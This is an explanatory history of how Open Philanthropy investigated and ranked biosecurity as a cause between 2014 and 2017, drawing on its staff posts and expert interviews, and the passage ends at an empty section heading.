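# How Open Philanthropy Chose Biosecurity: Early Investigations, Staff and First Grants, 2014 to 2017

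## How did GiveWell Labs choose causes, and why did it turn to catastrophic risks?

Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is an American funder that studies where donations do the most good and recommends grants. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. One field it supports is biosecurity, which its staff use to mean work on natural pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons, and legitimate research whose results or accidents could cause great harm. Between 2013 and 2015, staff compared a range of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks bad enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse, and ranked biosecurity first. They then hired a specialist, and by early 2017 they had recommended over $21 million in biosecurity grants.

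### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

The project grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with good evidence behind them. In September 2011, Karnofsky announced GiveWell Labs, a new arm that would use about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and consider any giving opportunity in any field (*Announcing GiveWell Labs*, 2011). Donors had already promised it at least $1 million.

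GiveWell started GiveWell Labs partly for practical reasons. GiveWell never knew whether a recommendation would bring a charity $1,000 or $1 million, so it could recommend only groups able to use any sum well. Karnofsky wrote in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011) that this served people who gave under $1 million a year, but that larger donors usually want to fund whole projects. He also thought that newcomers to giving cannot tell where the best opportunities are, so it is dangerous for them to guess at one field and stick with it. He acknowledged that a funder who works across many fields lacks a specialist's contacts and experience, and may end up giving on whims. He first planned to handle this with "low-touch" funding that would demand little expertise from the staff, but he gave up that approach within two years.

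GiveWell already had ties to two very large donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Tuna meant to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. By June 2012, Good Ventures and GiveWell planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, as Karnofsky reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012), though each kept full authority over its own money.

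GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. At first, only the name, logo and website were new, and the staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures (Karnofsky, *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, 2014). On June 1, 2017, the project became a separate limited liability company. It gave up some tax benefits but could now recommend investments and, potentially, political contributions (Karnofsky, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, 2017). It became Coefficient Giving after other donors had joined, when many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

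### Choosing the cause first

*Strategic cause selection* (Karnofsky, May 2, 2012) made the argument that shaped GiveWell Labs' later work. Karnofsky thought that most major foundations begin by choosing broad areas, such as US education or the environment. Their staff then talk to people in the field and draw up a strategy, and finally they find grantees and work with them. He had few objections to the second and third steps, but he thought foundations chose their areas almost entirely "from the heart", with no systematic review. Yet he guessed that the choice of cause accounts for most of the difference between one philanthropist's results and another's.

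This was a guess, which Karnofsky called a working hypothesis. He had read about 100 philanthropic success stories and begun to survey what the big foundations fund. Such reading can show how foundations choose causes, but not how much results differ between them. A later example makes the idea more plausible. According to figures in Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, the 2025 successor to the post, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly a hundred times the research money. If money is spread that unevenly, a donor who picks a cause by feeling could easily choose one where an extra dollar adds little.

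Karnofsky first tried to define a good cause in *Strategic Cause Selection*, using four criteria. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and a better one that somebody can describe. The cause should lack customers, voters or local donors who would close that gap without philanthropy, and it should lack strong philanthropic funders. Where strong funders did exist, they should be getting good results. The last two criteria are in tension, and the fourth was later dropped.

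A week later, Karnofsky (2012) listed four priorities in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*: global health and nutrition, which came first; scientific research; "meta-research", or improving the incentives that academics face; and global catastrophic risks, among which he mentioned climate change, nuclear proliferation and bioterrorism. He did not list natural pandemics, which were half of what later became the biosecurity program.

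His case for catastrophic risks was mostly about incentives. The harm would spread so widely that no company has enough reason to pay for prevention, and no interest group has enough reason to lobby a government for it. Few philanthropists worked on these risks either. Of 82 foundations that his team examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats and, climate change aside, none on any other catastrophic risk. He also raised a problem that the field has faced ever since, which is that it is extremely hard to tell whether a project worked when the event it targets would probably not have happened anyway.

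### Three criteria and three depths of study

By May 2013, GiveWell Labs had dropped the "low-touch" idea. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) now treated the cause as the basic unit of analysis, meaning a set of problems that involve interacting people and organisations and call for overlapping knowledge. GiveWell's staff had tried to assess a single group, the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, and found that they first had to survey the other funders around it. They therefore planned to choose causes first and then look for people to specialise in them.

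For each cause, GiveWell Labs asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it. A year later, it had turned these questions into the criteria of importance, tractability and crowdedness. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, defined them for political causes. Importance is the humanitarian benefit that a small, medium or large victory would bring. Tractability is how likely such a victory is, soon or eventually. Crowdedness is how much of the existing advocacy is aimed at similar goals, and whether it leaves gaps that a new funder could fill.

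He acknowledged that these tools were rough. His staff could sort areas only into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, and had limited confidence even in that. Crowdedness was also hard to judge, since a field could have many academics but hardly any think tanks. He therefore favoured causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did at least as well on the other two as other causes that stood out on the same one.

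The method is somewhat circular. Karnofsky wrote that the staff also judged causes as a whole and often revised the criteria to reflect those judgments, so a good score partly restates an opinion they already held. The definitions also came from politics, where people can usually describe what a victory would look like, which is much harder for a catastrophe that may never happen. Alexander Berger still reused much of the wording when he ranked catastrophic risks in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* in June 2014. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since replaced the term "crowdedness" with "neglectedness". It also gives significantly more weight to importance than it once did, and somewhat less to tractability because that proved hard to predict.

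The criteria guided a sequence of studies, starting with a shallow investigation of about 20 hours. Karnofsky described the routine in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), the transcript of a call with four researchers who wanted GiveWell to think harder about long-run effects. A staff member phoned two or three people who knew the field, read what they sent and wrote it up. He compared the starting point to what a person knows after reading one magazine article. Of the three questions, he liked crowdedness best at this stage, because it was the one staff could answer with a few calls. A medium-depth investigation put the same questions to about 30 people over several months, so the answers depended less on which people staff happened to reach.

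The next step was a commitment of several years, ideally under a program officer, a specialist who works full time on one cause. Open Philanthropy had nobody ready for such a post in October 2013. As a stopgap, Karnofsky (2013) proposed in *Deep Investigations of New Causes* to learn by making grants and consulting contracts of around $100,000 each, without much vetting. Fifty would cost $5 million, which he said was a fraction of one percent of what Good Ventures expected to give.

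Biosecurity was not in the running at that point. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, counted ten published shallow investigations and one of medium depth, and listed seven candidates for deeper work:

- labor mobility
- geoengineering research
- criminal justice reform
- factory farming
- open science
- malaria control
- the history of philanthropy

The absence is weak evidence of what the staff thought of pandemics. They chose causes partly by whether they had a plan and a person to study each one, and they didn't publish their biosecurity write-up until January 2014.

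### Dangerous technology, pandemics and progress

Karnofsky believed that economic growth and new technology do good on balance and in ways nobody predicts. The most worrying objection he knew was that a large enough disaster could halt that progress, and this led him to catastrophic risks. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, Karnofsky (2013) listed seven candidates, which he numbered but did not call a ranking. The first was more powerful technology, particularly nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence, which could make wars, terrorist acts and accidents more dangerous. The second was natural pandemics. The others were climate change, a slowdown in innovation, scarcity of some key resource, natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and an oppressive government with wide reach.

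He thought the odds that any of these would kill everyone within a century or so were "quite low". A natural disease would need a historically unusual mix of deadliness and contagiousness. A weapon would have to be far more destructive than any in existence, and someone would have to use it. Superpowers had no motive to do so, and rogue groups had a poor record of obtaining the most powerful weapons. Even then, people in remote places or government refuges would probably survive.

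Tom Griffiths, a reader of GiveWell's blog, challenged the weakest part of this argument. He wrote that the resources needed to do great damage might keep shrinking until a few people could do what once took a superpower. Engineered pathogens seemed to him one route, though he doubted that such attackers would be competent enough to kill everyone. Karnofsky largely agreed, but answered that there has usually been a long lag between the invention of a powerful weapon and malicious individuals getting hold of it, as with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for biology, because a bomb needs rare material and a large plant, whereas a pathogen copies itself.

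Two months later, Karnofsky (2013) argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* that faster development is probably safer than slower development. With faster development, someone could design a dangerous synthetic pandemic sooner, but the means to manage one would also arrive sooner, which would shorten the time between threat and defence. This argument holds only if general progress produces the defence. He allowed for exceptions, such as a risk that people identify early and have a promising plan to avert, but knew of no compelling example. He also left open whether work on a particular risk might be better than work on growth.

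The staff knew little about catastrophic risks as a whole. In a February overview of them, GiveWell (2014) relied mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and called its own inquiry "rather cursory". The staff knew of no reliable estimate of the total risk. They used the record of mass extinctions to make a naive estimate of the risk from natural catastrophes, about one in a million per century, and said they could believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. They guessed, with "very limited confidence", that new technology posed a significantly higher and growing risk. They had firmer evidence on funding. The handful of groups that worked on catastrophic risks in general had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year.

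### How much do future generations count?

The figures rested on an ethical question about the value of future lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the biggest difference was between the second and the third, not between the first and the second as most people believe, because killing the last one percent would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived after them. Other philosophers deny that it is bad if possible people never come to exist. Shulman explained both positions to the staff in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), along with an objection from economists such as William Nordhaus that valuing the future that highly would seem to require sacrifices that people alive today will not accept.

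The answer determines which disaster risks a funder should spend money on. In an email exchange in early 2014 (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" on this question. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. In a recorded conversation that January, which Open Philanthropy (2014) published, Karnofsky told them he saw little use in sharply distinguishing global catastrophes from threats to humanity's existence, and pointed out that half of the shallow investigations dealt with catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser replied that they were the ones that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies.

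Karnofsky (2014) gave his full answer that July in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*. He accepted that most of the good a donor does may come through effects on later generations. He put only limited weight on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stronger claim that so many people could live if humanity settles space that this possibility outweighs every present concern. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in the reasoning, but it relied on largely speculative predictions about the distant future, and he did not want such an argument to determine his decisions.

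He also denied that the importance of the far future was enough to make the case for work on catastrophes. He argued that the people who did most for later generations had mainly been solving problems of their own time, and gave the steam engine as an example. Donors also learn more from tangible work, because they can see the results. He therefore called catastrophic risk a promising area but declined to call it the most important one. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because very few people before the twentieth century tried to prevent a global catastrophe, and a success would have left little trace. The poor record of far-sighted projects may therefore reflect how few there were.

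Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had since joined the staff, accepted Bostrom's premise for the sake of argument in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). He distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone, and defended a "dual focus" on both. Many people who care about the far future would instead spend almost everything on level 2, because they think humanity would recover from anything less.

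In Beckstead's argument, the long-term risk from level 1 events is the chance of such an event times the chance that civilisation never fully recovers. The long-term risk from level 2 events is the chance of extinction. He thought level 1 events were much more likely than level 2 events for almost every risk, with AI as the possible exception, so even a modest chance of failed recovery would make the two long-term risks roughly comparable. Beckstead gave no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is 50 times as likely as one that kills everybody. A 2 percent chance of failed recovery would then make the two long-term risks equal.

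The argument depends on whether civilization would recover from a catastrophe, and there is little evidence about that. Historians do not agree on why science and living standards began to advance so quickly in recent centuries, so nobody can say with confidence that they would do so again. The 1918 influenza killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's population and each of the world wars at most 4 percent, and progress continued. The Black Death killed far more, perhaps 17 to 45 percent, but came before the rapid progress began. Beckstead suggested that a larger shock could do lasting damage if it struck the few regions where innovative science is concentrated, or gave power to an authoritarian state. He also considered whether a disaster could serve as a warning, but doubted that it would help people prepare for other dangers, since the 1918 pandemic did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.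 A reader who accepts the rest of the argument could still reject its conclusion if they put the chance of failed recovery at one in ten thousand.

Karnofsky doubted that the far future should dominate a donor's choices, and Beckstead assumed that it should, yet both came to favour work on disasters that most of humanity would survive. Karnofsky compared catastrophic risks with other causes, such as aid to the poor and scientific research, and found no clear winner, while Beckstead asked only which catastrophes to work on. Beckstead's post appeared five months after the March 2015 ranking that put biosecurity first, and it set out assumptions that he and several colleagues already held. It is therefore better evidence of how they thought than of what led to the decision.

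Pandemic work can be worth doing even without the long-term premise. Shulman had told the staff that donors can assess disasters from which humanity would recover as they do bednets, by lives lost and economic damage. GiveWell judged that such risks might suit philanthropy even if they never threatened the far future. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people. If a pandemic of that size comes once a century, the average toll is roughly 500,000 to a million deaths a year.

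That figure shows the size of the problem, but neither Karnofsky nor Beckstead tried to estimate in these posts how many of those deaths a grant could prevent, or at what cost. The long-term premise mattered when comparing catastrophic risks with other causes. Karnofsky wrote that without his view of future generations he would probably have favoured aid to the poor in developing countries. The premise also affects which pandemics a funder prepares for. A funder who counts only people alive today can plan around outbreaks like that of 1918, while Beckstead's argument concerns pandemics several times as deadly, which the modern world has not experienced.

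## What did the early investigations find out about biosecurity?

GiveWell's staff began looking at biosecurity in 2013 because they thought it might be a global catastrophic risk. When they published their shallow investigation, GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014), in January 2014, they still listed that as an open question. They called the work "rather cursory". It relied mainly on conversations with four people between July and October 2013:

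- Paula Olsiewski, a program director at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation
- Michael Osterholm, head of an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota
- Jennifer Olsen, who managed pandemic work at the Skoll Global Threats Fund
- Tom Inglesby, head of the Center for Health Security, a think tank that was then part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC)

### Natural and engineered threats

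Olsiewski said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that people group pandemics, bioterrorism and scientific accidents under biosecurity because better public health preparation would help with all of them. The staff treated these risks separately from ordinary global health work, which mostly deals with diseases that are always present and that local services manage.

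The early investigators guessed that natural pandemics were the largest threat at the time, and that new biotechnology could create greater risks in the medium or long term. GiveWell's *A conversation with Michael Osterholm on July 30, 2013 about pandemics* (2013) supports the first guess. Osterholm thought natural pandemics were the most significant biosecurity threat in the world, and that the most likely kinds of bioterrorism would harm fewer people than a flu pandemic.

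Second, the staff expected dangerous work to require less and less training. They also saw "at least the conceptual possibility" that dual use research, their term for legitimate work with dangerous potential, could create a pathogen far more harmful than any natural one. For this they cited an essay by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. Inglesby had also warned them that such research could end in catastrophe.

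They knew of no systematic estimate of any of these risks. Olsiewski had seen none for bioterrorism. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby said that the probability of an attack or a flu pandemic was "indeterminate" and that nobody should assume it was low. There is more evidence for flu, however. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Marc Lipsitch about biosecurity, January 29, 2014* (2014), the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch counted four flu pandemics in the previous hundred years, one of them very deadly. The staff had no such record for engineered pathogens, so the claim that these would become the greater danger was much harder to check.

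GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Philip Russell on December 16, 2013* (2013) records an interview with a retired army general and former adviser to the US health department. Russell took bioterrorism seriously but thought that synthetic pathogens would remain a fairly limited threat for the foreseeable future. He saw no sense in spending money on them until scientists understood the threat better. GiveWell's staff published their write-up the following month without listing him among their interviewees or mentioning his view.

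The people GiveWell interviewed in 2014 mostly agreed about current threats but disagreed about future ones. David Relman, a professor of medicine at Stanford, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with David Relman on February 12, 2014* (2014) that natural threats had been the greater concern so far, but that the balance would begin to shift toward man-made ones within five to ten years. George Poste, a scientist at Arizona State University, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with George Poste on February 12, 2014* (2014) that it was hard to predict which would be worse. He thought a terrorist attack was more likely than an accident with synthetic biology. Laurie Garrett, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Laurie Garrett on January 23, 2014* (2014) that an accident was more likely, because so few rules governed the research.

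### Government money and private money

The staff had better figures on spending. Researchers at Inglesby's center had calculated that the US government spent $5,559.6 million on civilian biodefense in 2012. Of this, $478.3 million, or 8.6 percent, went to programs devoted solely to biodefense. The rest went to programs that also had other aims, such as scientific research or general disaster preparedness.

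Foundations spent far less. Sloan spent about $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010, or roughly $4.4 million a year, and then left the field. Skoll, the only foundation the staff knew of with a dedicated biosecurity program, spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

| US federal spending in 2012 | Compared with Sloan's yearly average | Compared with Skoll in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| All civilian biodefense | about 1,260 to 1 | about 3,700 to 1 |
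| Programs solely for biodefense | about 110 to 1 | about 320 to 1 |

These ratios are misleading. They compare different years, and Sloan had already left by 2012. They also omit the Gates Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The staff knew that Gates had supported relevant work but gave no figure for it. Rockefeller had planned to award $14.5 million to disease surveillance networks between 2008 and 2011, or about $3.6 million a year if spread evenly. Adding that to Skoll's figure would cut the 3,700-to-1 ratio to about 1,100 to 1.

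The government also buys things that few foundations could afford, such as vaccine stockpiles. The staff had no total for spending on policy research and advocacy, a figure that a new funder would want. Some of that spending was also publicly funded. Inglesby's center had a budget of about $6 million a year, mainly from UPMC, three federal departments and agencies, Sloan and Gates.

The people interviewed disagreed about which foundations were still active. Olsiewski said that the MacArthur Foundation had left the field. Amy Smithson, an expert on biological weapons, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Amy Smithson on February 4, 2014* (2014) that MacArthur had largely stopped funding work to prevent the spread of such weapons. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, October 6, 2014* (2014), Gigi Gronvall, a colleague of Inglesby's, listed MacArthur as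 a current funder of research on dual use problems. She also named the Smith Richardson Foundation, which the staff had not mentioned in January. Karnofsky had liked crowdedness as an early test because a few phone calls could settle it, but in this case the answer depended partly on whom the staff called.

Still, nobody described the field as crowded. One reason, Olsen suggested in GiveWell's *A conversation with Jennifer Olsen on September 23, 2013* (2013), is that pandemic work has no single disease to defeat, so it does not fit the way foundations usually plan. Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years and then moves on, so its departure is not strong evidence that the work was unrewarding. Olsiewski told GiveWell that the program had helped bring about federal guidance on sales of potentially dangerous DNA and get the FBI involved in synthetic biology. She had run grants at Sloan and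 was describing her own foundation's record, but the changes she named were specific enough to check.

Inglesby also told GiveWell that the budgets of federal biosecurity agencies had fallen by about half in five years, and that people were leaving the field. Smithson said spending had increased hugely since 2001, to over $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2014. The two were probably counting different programs from different starting points. The staff gave a total for only one year, so their figure doesn't show whether spending was rising or falling.

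### What could a new funder do?

The staff said they lacked "a strong sense of the interventions available". Because the government already spent so much, they expected a philanthropist to work mainly through research and advocacy. They suggested better disease surveillance, stronger oversight of dual use research, new vaccines and faster ways to make them, larger stockpiles, and studies of the risks.

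The staff also cited a 2011 report by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, which gave the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. They concluded that further research would probably turn up more openings for philanthropy. But the poor grades were evidence only that the country was unprepared, not that a donor could do much about it, especially if the main obstacles were inside government.

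The staff left three questions for later: how large the risks were, what gaps others had left, and where a donor's money would do the most good. These closely match the three criteria they used to judge every cause. The January write-up was therefore only a reason to keep studying biosecurity, and the staff presented it that way.

They interviewed at least nine more people between January and October 2014. Garrett suggested that a funder pay for research into which threats would be most dangerous over the next ten to twenty years and which policies would counter them most cheaply. Osterholm had already proposed something similar, a systematic review of all biosecurity risks. Either project would have helped address the lack of estimates that made the cause so hard to rank.

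Experts disagreed about surveillance, which the staff had listed as an opportunity. Skoll's largest projects asked members of the public to report their own symptoms, so that health workers could spot outbreaks sooner. Olsen cited a study in which the delay before newspapers reported an outbreak fell from about 170 days in 1996 to about 23 in 2009. Garrett and Poste both wanted more surveillance, though Poste complained that lobbying by contractors had preserved funding for BioWatch, a federal detection program with many limitations.

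Lipsitch was more doubtful. He told GiveWell that even a hundredfold improvement in bird sampling would probably not identify dangerous flu strains in time to act. He was more hopeful about disease surveillance in people, but saw some groupthink in the enthusiasm for social media and big data.

Two experts who worked in Britain questioned whether a funder should focus so narrowly on pandemics. One, a former senior official of the World Health Organization, argued in GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. David Heymann on February 17, 2014* (2014) that philanthropists should strengthen public health systems in general. A good national laboratory helps with everyday disease and can also catch an outbreak early. If Heymann was right, the line the staff had drawn between biosecurity and ordinary global health was a poor guide to spending. The other expert ran CORDS, a group that connects regional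 surveillance networks. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor Nigel Lightfoot on April 1, 2014* (2014), he recalled that flu experts had been watching for bird flu in Southeast Asia, and that the world overlooked swine flu in Mexico for six weeks in 2009.

They also differed over advocacy. Lipsitch wanted more of it. He pointed out that campaigners paid far more attention to antibiotics in farming, which he thought contributed to well under 1,000 American deaths a year, than to policies that might save millions of people in a pandemic. Russell warned that policy papers alone would not change how the government buys vaccines and drugs, because the companies with contracts employ powerful lobbyists. He advised funders to find ways to get outside ideas adopted, and to train people who could argue for them.

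### The dispute over risky influenza research

The sharpest disagreement was about experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Scientists do these experiments to learn how a pandemic might start. The US National Institutes of Health had funded some of this work. A federal advisory board had at first voted against publishing the results, but they were later published.

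Lipsitch saw very limited evidence of benefits from the experiments, and thought they increased the risk of a disastrous accident. He wanted experts with no stake in the research to assess its risks and benefits. The officials who might fund such a study, mainly at the US health department, also funded the experiments, so there was a clear case for private money. Relman thought that some experiments should not be done at all. He said that the National Institutes of Health and influenza researchers had dominated the debate, and that funders could widen it by paying for workshops, essays and new academic programs.

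Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Wendy Barclay on October 2, 2014* (2014) records the opposing view the staff heard. Barclay held a chair in influenza virology at Imperial College London, so any restrictions would affect her own field. She argued that scientific knowledge is valuable in itself, that the research might lead to better vaccines, and that it could show how deadly a future pandemic was likely to be. She thought some work with live viruses had to continue, and that the focus should be on making it safer.

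She and Lipsitch agreed that the risks were very uncertain. He thought a thorough assessment would very likely clarify whether the research should continue, but she thought any figures would be arbitrary, and said that British regulators had dropped a similar practice because people could argue over the numbers forever. However, she was objecting to making researchers do a formal calculation, and her objection applies less to the single independent study of the whole field that Lipsitch wanted.

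Barclay also conceded to Open Philanthropy that scientists could have reached some of the same conclusions with less dangerous viruses, and that they had an incentive to choose dangerous ones because leading journals were more likely to publish the results. She suggested that a philanthropist fund safety studies, at £200,000 to £1 million each, or a round table where the two sides could look for some agreement.

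Gronvall advised against building a program around this one controversy, since similar alarms had come and gone. She thought improving safety rules would be easier than stopping dangerous research, and that foundations could best help by developing new safety protocols. Heymann opposed limits on publication, which he thought many countries could not enforce. But Relman and Poste thought scientists should sometimes share sensitive results only with a limited group.

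On October 17, 2014, within days of the October interviews, the government announced a pause in funding for new experiments of this kind on influenza and two other viruses, and a review of their risks and benefits, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2014). Lipsitch had asked for such an assessment nine months earlier. The government's review gave a foundation less reason to pay for one, though there was not necessarily less need for independent critics. When Open Philanthropy later advertised for a specialist, it listed among its early interests policy work to reduce the risks of dual use research "without impeding scientific progress" (*Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness Senior Program Officer Job Posting*).

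### Whom the staff asked

By October 2014 the staff had interviewed at least fourteen people about biosecurity, roughly half the number they had in mind for a medium-depth investigation. Eleven worked in the United States and three in Britain. None worked in Asia, although several named China or Southeast Asia as a likely source of new diseases.

The staff often asked the people they interviewed to suggest others. At least seven of the fourteen interviewees were on a list of contacts from an earlier interviewee. Doing so is a quick way into an unfamiliar field, but it tends to lead to people who know and respect one another.

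The original four also had reason to welcome a new funder. Olsiewski and Olsen worked for foundations that had funded this kind of work, and Sloan had supported both Osterholm's center and Inglesby's. Inglesby's Center for Health Security later received grants from Open Philanthropy. Four interviewees from outside the center had suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff talk to people there, and Russell praised its program for training young specialists. Their comments may well reflect the quality of the center's work, but in a field with so few funders and institutions, it is hard to tell how much they reflect its central position instead.

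The interviews did more to show where the experts disagreed than to resolve their disagreements. Barclay gave a serious defence of research that others wanted to restrict, and Russell and Heymann challenged the assumptions of the January write-up. The staff published notes on all of these conversations but did not explain in the notes which objections had persuaded them.

Open Philanthropy promised a fuller write-up in March 2015, when it ranked biosecurity first. Staff were still working on it that September, according to *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015), and it is unclear whether they published it. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still has the January 2014 text on its *Biosecurity* page, with the same four interviews and the same label of "shallow investigation".

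## Why was biosecurity ranked first, and who was hired to lead it?

While the interviews were under way, Alexander Berger drew up a shortlist of catastrophic risks. The staff hoped to make substantial commitments to some of them by the end of 2014. In his June post, Berger wrote that these risks as a group did well on importance and crowdedness but badly on tractability, partly because people have little experience of such disasters. He tentatively judged that the stakes and the lack of other funders made up for this.

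### Why human-made risks seemed worse

Berger thought that human-made risks were probably a larger threat than natural ones such as asteroids and volcanoes, partly because humanity has survived the natural ones for so long. Modern humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If natural risks had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 300,000 years would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. Since humans are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than that. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so the same reasoning can't show that their risks are low.

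Berger noted that anthropic bias can make this reasoning suspect. Only survivors can look back at the record. If 1,000 planets each had a species that faced this 10 percent risk, about 42 of the species would remain after 300,000 years, and all of them would see an unbroken history of survival. They would be wrong to conclude from it that they had never been in much danger.

He had better evidence from particular hazards. A US National Research Council report put the chance of an asteroid impact that might cause a global catastrophe at one in 700,000 a year, or about one in 7,000 a century. NASA had already tracked 93 percent of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries, which left a risk of roughly one in 100,000. A survey like this is largely free of anthropic bias, because it shows where the asteroids are now. Volcanoes worried Berger more.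 Eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures seemed to happen at most once in 10,000 years, but nobody could prevent them.

The survival argument applies much less to pandemics, because it concerns extinction, and a disease can kill a large share of humanity without coming close to that, as the Black Death did. Berger also acknowledged that the modern world is so interconnected that some natural disasters could be unlike anything in the past. His colleague Howie Lempel, who investigated biosecurity for the project, later gave another reason to doubt the argument in an interview, Wiblin and Lempel's *Howie Lempel on why we aren't worried enough about the next pandemic* (2017). HIV, SARS and Zika all emerged as new threats within about a century, so people can't assume that their ancestors already faced the worst diseases.

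### Berger's three contenders

Berger then looked at what other philanthropists funded. His impression was that American donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. This left three leading contenders, which he listed in the order he would have chosen them that day:

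1. Biosecurity
2. Research on geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, and on how to govern it
3. Risks from artificial intelligence

He guessed that each might have a 1 percent chance or more of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, though he thought such figures were very hard to estimate.

Biosecurity came first because it covered both natural pandemics, a likely current threat, and engineered pathogens, a more speculative future one, so the case for it did not depend entirely on the view that human-made risks are worse. Berger still did not know what a philanthropist should fund in biosecurity, and he had the same problem with geoengineering. Scientists wanted to study geoengineering, and he found only about $10 million a year of identifiable funding worldwide, but some people feared that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

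Berger was least sure about AI. Most academic researchers in the field did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But the cause interested him because he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern. He guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two causes, if the project took it up at all.

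Karnofsky disagreed in a note he added to Berger's post. He saw AI as more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", because the stakes could justify the work even if it was unlikely to make a difference. He wanted to know whether experts had good reasons for not acting or had not looked into the question. He suspected they had not looked into it, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

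### The March 2015 ranking

Nine months later, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the global catastrophic risks it had studied. The staff had given up the idea of committing to a few causes in advance. They now had a longer list, and planned to place a "big bet" wherever they found a good opening, by which they meant a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. They also published a spreadsheet of informal ratings for more than a dozen risks. These are the ratings for four of them:

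| Cause | Priority | Level of risk | Openings for philanthropy | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |

Geomagnetic storms are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids.

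The staff gave no formula for combining the ratings, but other entries suggest how they weighed them. They put nuclear weapons in the third tier despite a medium-high risk, because they saw few suitable openings left. They put antibiotic resistance in the fifth tier despite relatively strong openings, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. Only biosecurity had both a high risk and openings that the staff felt fairly sure about.

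Open Philanthropy saw little difference in risk between biosecurity and AI. Its worst case for biosecurity was the release of a synthetic pathogen, perhaps one designed to kill as many people as possible. It thought this slightly more plausible than its worst case for AI, an extremely powerful system with the wrong goals, but called both highly uncertain. It was much more confident about natural disease, and put the chance of a major natural pandemic within a century at over 50 percent.

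These judgments had little data behind them. When a reader asked what the staff meant by calling some scenarios "somewhat conjunctive", Karnofsky replied that such a scenario needs several specific events to happen together, which makes it less likely. For the most uncertain risks, he added, "this is most of what we have to go on". The staff were comparing how many things would have to go wrong, which can help rank risks but not measure their size.

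Biosecurity also suited a specialist. The staff gave this as their first reason for the ranking, ahead of importance, tractability and crowdedness. Governments, international bodies, companies and charities all worked in the field, and the staff did not think generalists could get to know it quickly. By contrast, they described geoengineering and AI as thin fields, with few people or groups ready to take a grant.

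The March ranking was partly a work plan, showing where a new employee could soon spend a lot of money well. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to hire next, but a poor one for deciding which problem matters most. A cause could rank lower because nobody had yet built the groups that a funder would support. Those groups may be missing because other funders have neglected the field, and the staff normally counted neglect in a cause's favor.

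### Could small grants steer large government budgets?

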